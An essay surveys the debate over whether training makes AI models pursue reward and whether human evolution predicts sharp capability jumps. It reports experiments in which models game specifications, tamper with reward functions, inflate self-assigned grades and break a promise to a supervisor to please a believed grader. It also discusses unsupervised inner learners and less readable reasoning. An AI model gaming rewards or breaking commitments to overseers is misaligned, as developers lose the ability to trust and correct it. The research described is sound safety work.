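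In a 2022 essay, Turner imagined someone asking why an early agent would not think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. He replied that one might as well ask why it would not think about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he added a note saying that he had not understood how pretraining on text would make thoughts about reward possible so early, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. He left it to experiments to show whether this happens.

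Turner still denies that the cheating seen so far shows models pursuing reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he separates reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score, such as writing the expected answers into its code to pass a test. A model that rewrites its own reward function is pursuing reward. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards this kind of tampering, and reports that the model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He concedes that tampering is just one form of reward seeking, and that researchers lacked a reliable way to tell why a model acts as it does.

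A commenter thought that this contrast missed an intermediate case. He suggested that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wants to "solve the task", but its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. It might tamper with test code without caring about the reward signal itself.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, show that a model can learn to inflate its own reward without any clear desire for it. They trained two small models with REINFORCE, subtracting a running average from the reward. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. On a summarization task, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The training rule explains the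 inflated grades without any motive, because whenever the model happened to give itself a high grade, the update made high grades more likely. The experiment shows that training exploits a faulty grader, but not whether the model valued the reward.

Reasoning models present a similar difficulty. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after training to reason, and found that reinforcement learning raised the average rate of exploits on all but one of its evaluations. The trained models also wrote more about considerations relevant to gaming, but perhaps they only stated what the earlier models had left unstated.

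A better test changes only what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish.

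| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same happened with trivial choices of coding style. When the grader supposedly liked one kind of quotation mark and users or OpenAI's leaders liked another, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 evaluations. Training had little effect when the conflict was only between users and OpenAI's leaders. This is hard to explain as a learned trick for passing tests, since no such trick would make a model change its quotation marks to suit a belief about graders. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of style,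 this version shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model act on what it thinks will earn reward. They come from a single training run of o3, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was much clearer on some tasks than on others. The method also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal from further training.

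The late version of o3 comes close to Turner's definition in one respect. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and gave up the means of finishing the task, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. But Turner would admit that his forecast had failed only if ordinary training produced a model that chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal. In the promise test, o3 did what it thought the grader would reward but did not try to influence the grading.

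This result fits well with Pope's explanation that humans lacked the relevant concept, but less well with his hope for AI. Language models start reinforcement learning with concepts of both their graders and their developers' wishes, and in the o3 run the concept of the grader was the one that gained influence.

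## Does human evolution tell us anything about how AI will develop?

Pope's point about the missing concept was the last of five reasons he gave in 2022 for preferring evidence from human learning to evidence from human evolution. The other four concern how good each comparison is. He argued that training an AI is more like a human lifetime than like natural selection, because training and experience both change a mind directly. Brains and large neural networks also have far more adjustable parameters than genomes do, and the number of parameters greatly affects how a system learns.

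Human learning also gives researchers more to observe than evolution does. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have each acquired values. Their genes and upbringings differ slightly, so they cover a wider range of learning processes than the species' single evolutionary history, though still a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Researchers can study people now, whereas nobody knows exactly what selection favoured in ancestral humans.

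Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how a trained mind's values relate to its outer objective. He gave about 60 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution and 36 per cent to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and results from machine learning. He said he had not considered these weights very deeply, and later added that he had moved a lot of weight to machine learning after studying how neural networks generalise.

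Billions of people are not billions of independent examples, because nearly all of them share the reward circuitry of one species. Pope argues that a person who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out if given enormous power. That is good evidence about human reward circuitry, but an AI will have a different reward and a different upbringing. Pope also doesn't present human learning as perfect alignment, since most people would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with reward if it also killed someone they loved. He is encouraged that people's values still have a lot in common with what they found rewarding.

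### One training run or two?

The evolution argument treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, the period when people use a finished AI. Pope rejects this comparison because a modern child's brain learns from modern experience and keeps learning throughout life. No individual was trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two training runs of the same design on different data. The differences between them are unsurprising and do not show how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

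This is right about much of what modern people want, but a new training run with the same reward circuitry can still show how a proxy fails. Sugar still triggers reward in children, but now that soft drinks are common, that reward is a much poorer guide to nutrition than it once was. Similarly, an AI company might take an automatic grader that worked well on one set of tasks and use it to train a new model on tasks where the grader is easy to fool.

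Contraception fits Pope's description less well. The United States approved the pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. They were acting under new conditions on desires they had formed under the old ones. Pope can answer that their brains were still learning, but the same would be true of an AI that continues to learn after its release.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to Pope's essay and was not reassured by the idea of separate runs. He argued that if values depend so heavily on the details of each run, developers who keep changing the data, methods and capabilities of their models should expect the values to change too.

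### Why did human capabilities grow so fast?

Pope's April 2023 essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest that Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, held for challenges to its own views on AI. The essay is mainly about how quickly abilities grow. People who expect a sharp left turn often point out that selection improved brains slowly, and that humans then gained abilities far faster than selection could have added them. They expect something inside an AI to gain abilities faster than training could add them in the same way.

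In Pope's account, the human acceleration had a single cause. Animals learn all their lives, but when they die, what they learned is lost. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture, so each generation could start from what the last one knew. He estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds:

2 × 630 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

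1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000 updates passed on, if culture preserves one part in 10,000

Selection updates the genome once per generation, so culture comes out roughly 100,000 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that one brain update carries as much information as one generation of selection. Pope considers this cautious, because brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does. But a generation of selection tests many gene variants across a whole population, while a single brain update may only adjust how someone reaches for a cup. If a generation of selection carried as much information as 1,000 brain updates, culture's lead would fall to about 126-fold. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, so the argument would still hold, though the figure of 100,000 is unreliable.

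Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Companies put most of their computing power into training one large model, and do not spread it over millions of small learners that they then delete. He admits that each new model starts from scratch. But it also uses so much more computing power than the model before it that reusing the old work would speed things up only modestly. To repeat the human case for the same reasons, he says, a developer would have to do three things:

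1. Deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose own training objective contains nothing about human values.
2. Give this learner about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process.
3. Let it run without any supervision or intervention from the outer process.

He compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from the explosions because they would never use landmines.

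### Does a known cause make the precedent worthless?

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human acceleration, and AI development lacks that cause, there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress. Mowshowitz wrote that if civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to find that reassuring about AI, so what really happened must be some evidence in the other direction.

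How much the human jump in capabilities counts as evidence about AI depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation of it. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a jump in AI capabilities is 50 per cent likely. Suppose also that, if Pope is right, the human jump was 90 per cent likely whether or not AI will jump, and that, if he is wrong, it was 90 per cent likely if AI will jump and 30 per cent likely if it won't. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in Pope's explanation should then move from 50 to 54 per cent, and someone who is 50 per cent confident should move to 60. Pope's claim of "no evidence" would require certainty in his explanation, and his own 4 per cent from the year before is easier to defend.

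Mowshowitz also thought the three conditions were stricter than necessary. In his view, an inner learner is just as dangerous if nobody built it deliberately. It does not need a billionfold advantage, only enough of one to be better at the things that matter. Supervision will not help if the supervisor cannot keep up.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit (2023) disputed the explanation itself. Animals have many ways to pass information to their young besides genes, including teaching, imitation, chemical signals and structures such as beaver dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit took this as a sign that imitation could pass on a great deal of information, though monkeys are poor imitators, which weakens the example. If passing on knowledge was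 so valuable and the means were so common, it is odd that other species did not gain the benefit.

Kulveit suggested that culture may instead have been a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the useful ones survived. Something quite small could have started it. He imagined a world where anyone who repeats a certain 128-bit spell gains a 50 per cent advantage in fitness. Creatures there might have plenty of capacity to teach their young but make no progress until one of them stumbled on the spell. He thought we know too little to rule out a history like that, which would make sudden jumps in AI more plausible.

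One commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world, so knowledge could not build up faster than it was lost when individuals died. Kulveit answered that symbolic language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly. Another commenter doubted that there was a single sharp turn. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and independently in several places. On this view, people had culture for most of the species' history without explosive progress. Pope can say that knowledge accumulated slowly while populations were small, but then his arithmetic does not predict when the acceleration comes.

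Kulveit's remark that evolution kept the brains of other species mostly aligned also creates a difficulty for Pope's explanation of human values. A squirrel has genes that shape a learning brain, and it has no concept of fitness, yet most of what it does helps spread its genes. Two-level optimisation can explain why neither squirrels nor humans want fitness for its own sake, but not why human behaviour drifted so much further from promoting it. The explanation must also include the new surroundings that humans made for themselves, and a very capable AI could remake its surroundings too.

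### Does AI development have two levels too?

One of Pope's critics compared evolution with the AI industry instead of with gradient descent. A company writes code that contains a learning rule and a reward, and the code trains a network. The company looks at the result, changes the code and trains a new network from a random start. In this comparison, the company corresponds to natural selection, the code to the genome, and a training run to a lifetime. Pope can't easily reject this, because he also compares a training run to a lifetime. His better answer is that developers, unlike evolution, can correct particular behaviours during training and can train every new model on the same huge body of human writing.

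A commenter on Pope's essay thought that reasoning models nearly meet his three conditions. Such a model may write thousands of words before it answers, trying out ideas and building on the ones that work, and the training process adjusts it only afterwards. Another commenter replied that training can respond to what the model writes in its chain of reasoning, whereas selection cannot act directly on an animal's thoughts. The model also starts each chain with whatever it has already learned about human values, unlike a newborn. The same commenter expected developers to give up readable reasoning eventually, because English is not the best medium for every problem. That would make the chain harder to supervise.

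The model's parameters also stay fixed during a chain of thought, so its results are lost at the end unless someone saves them or trains on them. This looks like a small version of the bottleneck that Pope describes in animals. Kulveit had made a similar complaint about GPT-4, which could follow a new explanation in one conversation but didn't retain it for the next. He took this as a sign that AI learning is still very wasteful, contrary to what Pope says. If developers find a good way to let models keep what they learn, progress could speed up for a reason that does resemble culture.

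Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI development, but in a January 2025 review of the debate he argued for the same worry without relying on that model. He imagined a designer who, unlike evolution, can think ahead. She wants humans to spread their genes, and she adjusts their reward circuitry until they behave as she wishes in ancient Africa. The humans then continue learning on their own, keeping and building on the ideas that work, until they live in a world she never tested them in and want things that surprise her. Byrnes expects the same of an AI that can make discoveries without human help. He reasons, much as Yudkowsky does, that failed experiments correct the AI's false beliefs but nothing similar corrects its aims.

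Pope's points about death and the genome do not affect this version, which depends only on an AI that learns by itself for a long time. His confidence in continued supervision does affect it, because Byrnes's designer gets into trouble when her humans go far beyond anything she has checked. A developer who kept testing and correcting the AI would be better off, provided that the tests kept up with the AI.

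### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Pope did not rule out fast progress, and he named two routes to it that have nothing to do with evolution. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They could also collect new training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expected either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, to improve fewer abilities at once and to leave time for safety experiments. Mowshowitz thought both routes looked a lot like culture. He also asked why many fast copies of a human-level researcher would not accelerate progress by orders of magnitude.

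The first route is now open. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. The model proposed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every case, did the programming. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing time to match a result that took the expert 40.

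The models' efficiency in reaching a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, which much research lacks.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted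 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra speed, and the extra speed is half of the total, then AI accounts for about 40 per cent of current progress. That calculation leaves out AI's contribution before October 2025, but it puts Anthropic near the point where Pope expected the bend. So far he is right that the change is far smaller than a 100,000-fold jump. The comparison is less reassuring in calendar time, because culture took thousands of generations to transform human life, and making two years of progress in one year halves the time for testing each step. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

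### Will alignment carry over to more capable models?

Pope expected alignment techniques to mostly survive such jumps. He compared eight techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and predicted that no technique would clash disastrously with any advance. Training on human feedback, for example, should still work after developers find a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. A new architecture might disrupt some settings, but ordinary engineering could fix that. He made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, and he considered it riskier for AIs to refine their own training data, because a model's values come mostly from its data. In February 2024, Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reported that he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1 per cent.

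Mowshowitz replied that this evidence came from models of roughly similar ability, whereas the worry was always that the techniques would fail on much more capable ones. Models have since become far more capable, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reasons partly as Pope did, arguing that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

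METR staff reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

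None of this refutes Pope, since the reviewers did not find that alignment had collapsed as capabilities grew. But it does mean that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak support for him, because models too limited to do great harm would look safe whether or not their alignment had carried over. In 2023, Pope proposed a more direct test, which was to combine a randomly chosen alignment technique with a randomly chosen capability advance and measure whether the technique works less well than before.
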